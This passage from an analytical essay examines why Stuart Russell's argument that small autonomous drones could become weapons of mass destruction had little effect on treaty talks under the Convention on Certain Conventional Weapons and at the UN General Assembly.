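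Even the Future of Life Institute, which had paid for *Slaughterbots*, left the mass-destruction argument out of its closing statement, *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026). In it, Max Tegmark said that slaughterbots were "killing innocent civilians and proliferating to bad actors", but he did not mention how many people a few attackers could kill. This was a sensible choice for a short statement, since civilian deaths already made the matter urgent without a forecast. The omission also shows how far the campaign had moved from Russell's 2015 claim.

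### Why it had so little effect

The consensus rule is the usual explanation for why a large majority could not start negotiations at the November conference, and it does explain that. It does not explain why supporters of a treaty rarely used Russell's argument, since delegates did not need consensus to raise it in speeches.

Supporters can also get around the rule through Article 8 of the convention, which lets a state send the Secretary-General a written proposal for a new protocol. If a majority of the parties agree, which now means at least 65, he must call a negotiating conference open to all states. Human Rights Watch counted 70 parties in favour of negotiations in September 2026. Panama suggested exploring Article 8 that month, but states had not begun negotiations that way before the November conference.

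Supporters of a treaty had reason to hesitate about leaving the convention, because a treaty without Russia, the United States and China would leave out some of the countries best able to mass-produce drones. South Korea said that the work could be effective only if all major states were involved, and South Africa, which wanted negotiations, warned against moving them out of the convention. The supporters' wish to keep the military powers involved has therefore mattered as much as the rule that lets those powers block an agreement.

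Military interest best explains the lack of a treaty. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules whatever arguments were made for them, including humanitarian ones, so it would be unfair to treat the deadlock as a verdict on Russell's claim in particular. The value of small drones explains only part of this resistance. They have become far more valuable to armies since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so a ban would now require armies to give up more. But both governments already opposed binding rules in 2021, probably to keep their freedom to develop larger autonomous weapons or to avoid setting a precedent.

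The choice of forum explains more about the wording. Within weeks, many of the same governments supported the Assembly's resolution and worked on the rolling text, but only the resolution mentions arms races and the spread of weapons to armed groups. The Assembly's First Committee deals with international security, so such language is routine there. The comparison is imperfect because states can list their worries in a resolution's preamble, while a set of draft rules has less room for them.

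The CCW could address Russell's fear that armies' suppliers will also sell small autonomous drones to terrorists. Its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers forbids the parties to transfer those weapons to any state or "non-State entity". Negotiators could copy that rule for small autonomous drones without going beyond humanitarian law or classifying the drones as weapons of mass destruction. The rule would not limit how many drones a country made for itself.

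Diplomats also found the argument hard to use. It depends on an arsenal that nobody has built, and governments disagree about whether the term "weapon of mass destruction" could apply to it. Humanitarian objections apply even to a single drone, and lawyers can turn them into rules by adapting existing treaties. Russell's argument leads towards limits on production, which are hard to verify. It also gives governments that believe it a reason to build the weapons before their enemies do.

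These difficulties best explain why treaty supporters made so little use of the argument. Austria or Brazil could have made it central to their case without worrying about their own arsenals. They relied instead on human control and humanitarian law, probably because they thought those grounds would win more support, though diplomats seldom explain such choices in public.

States could still ban the drones that Russell worries about. The ICRC, Türk and Stop Killer Robots all want the instrument due in 2028 to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, which would include these drones. If states adopt that ban, Russell will get much of what he asked for in 2015, though mostly because of arguments that other people made.
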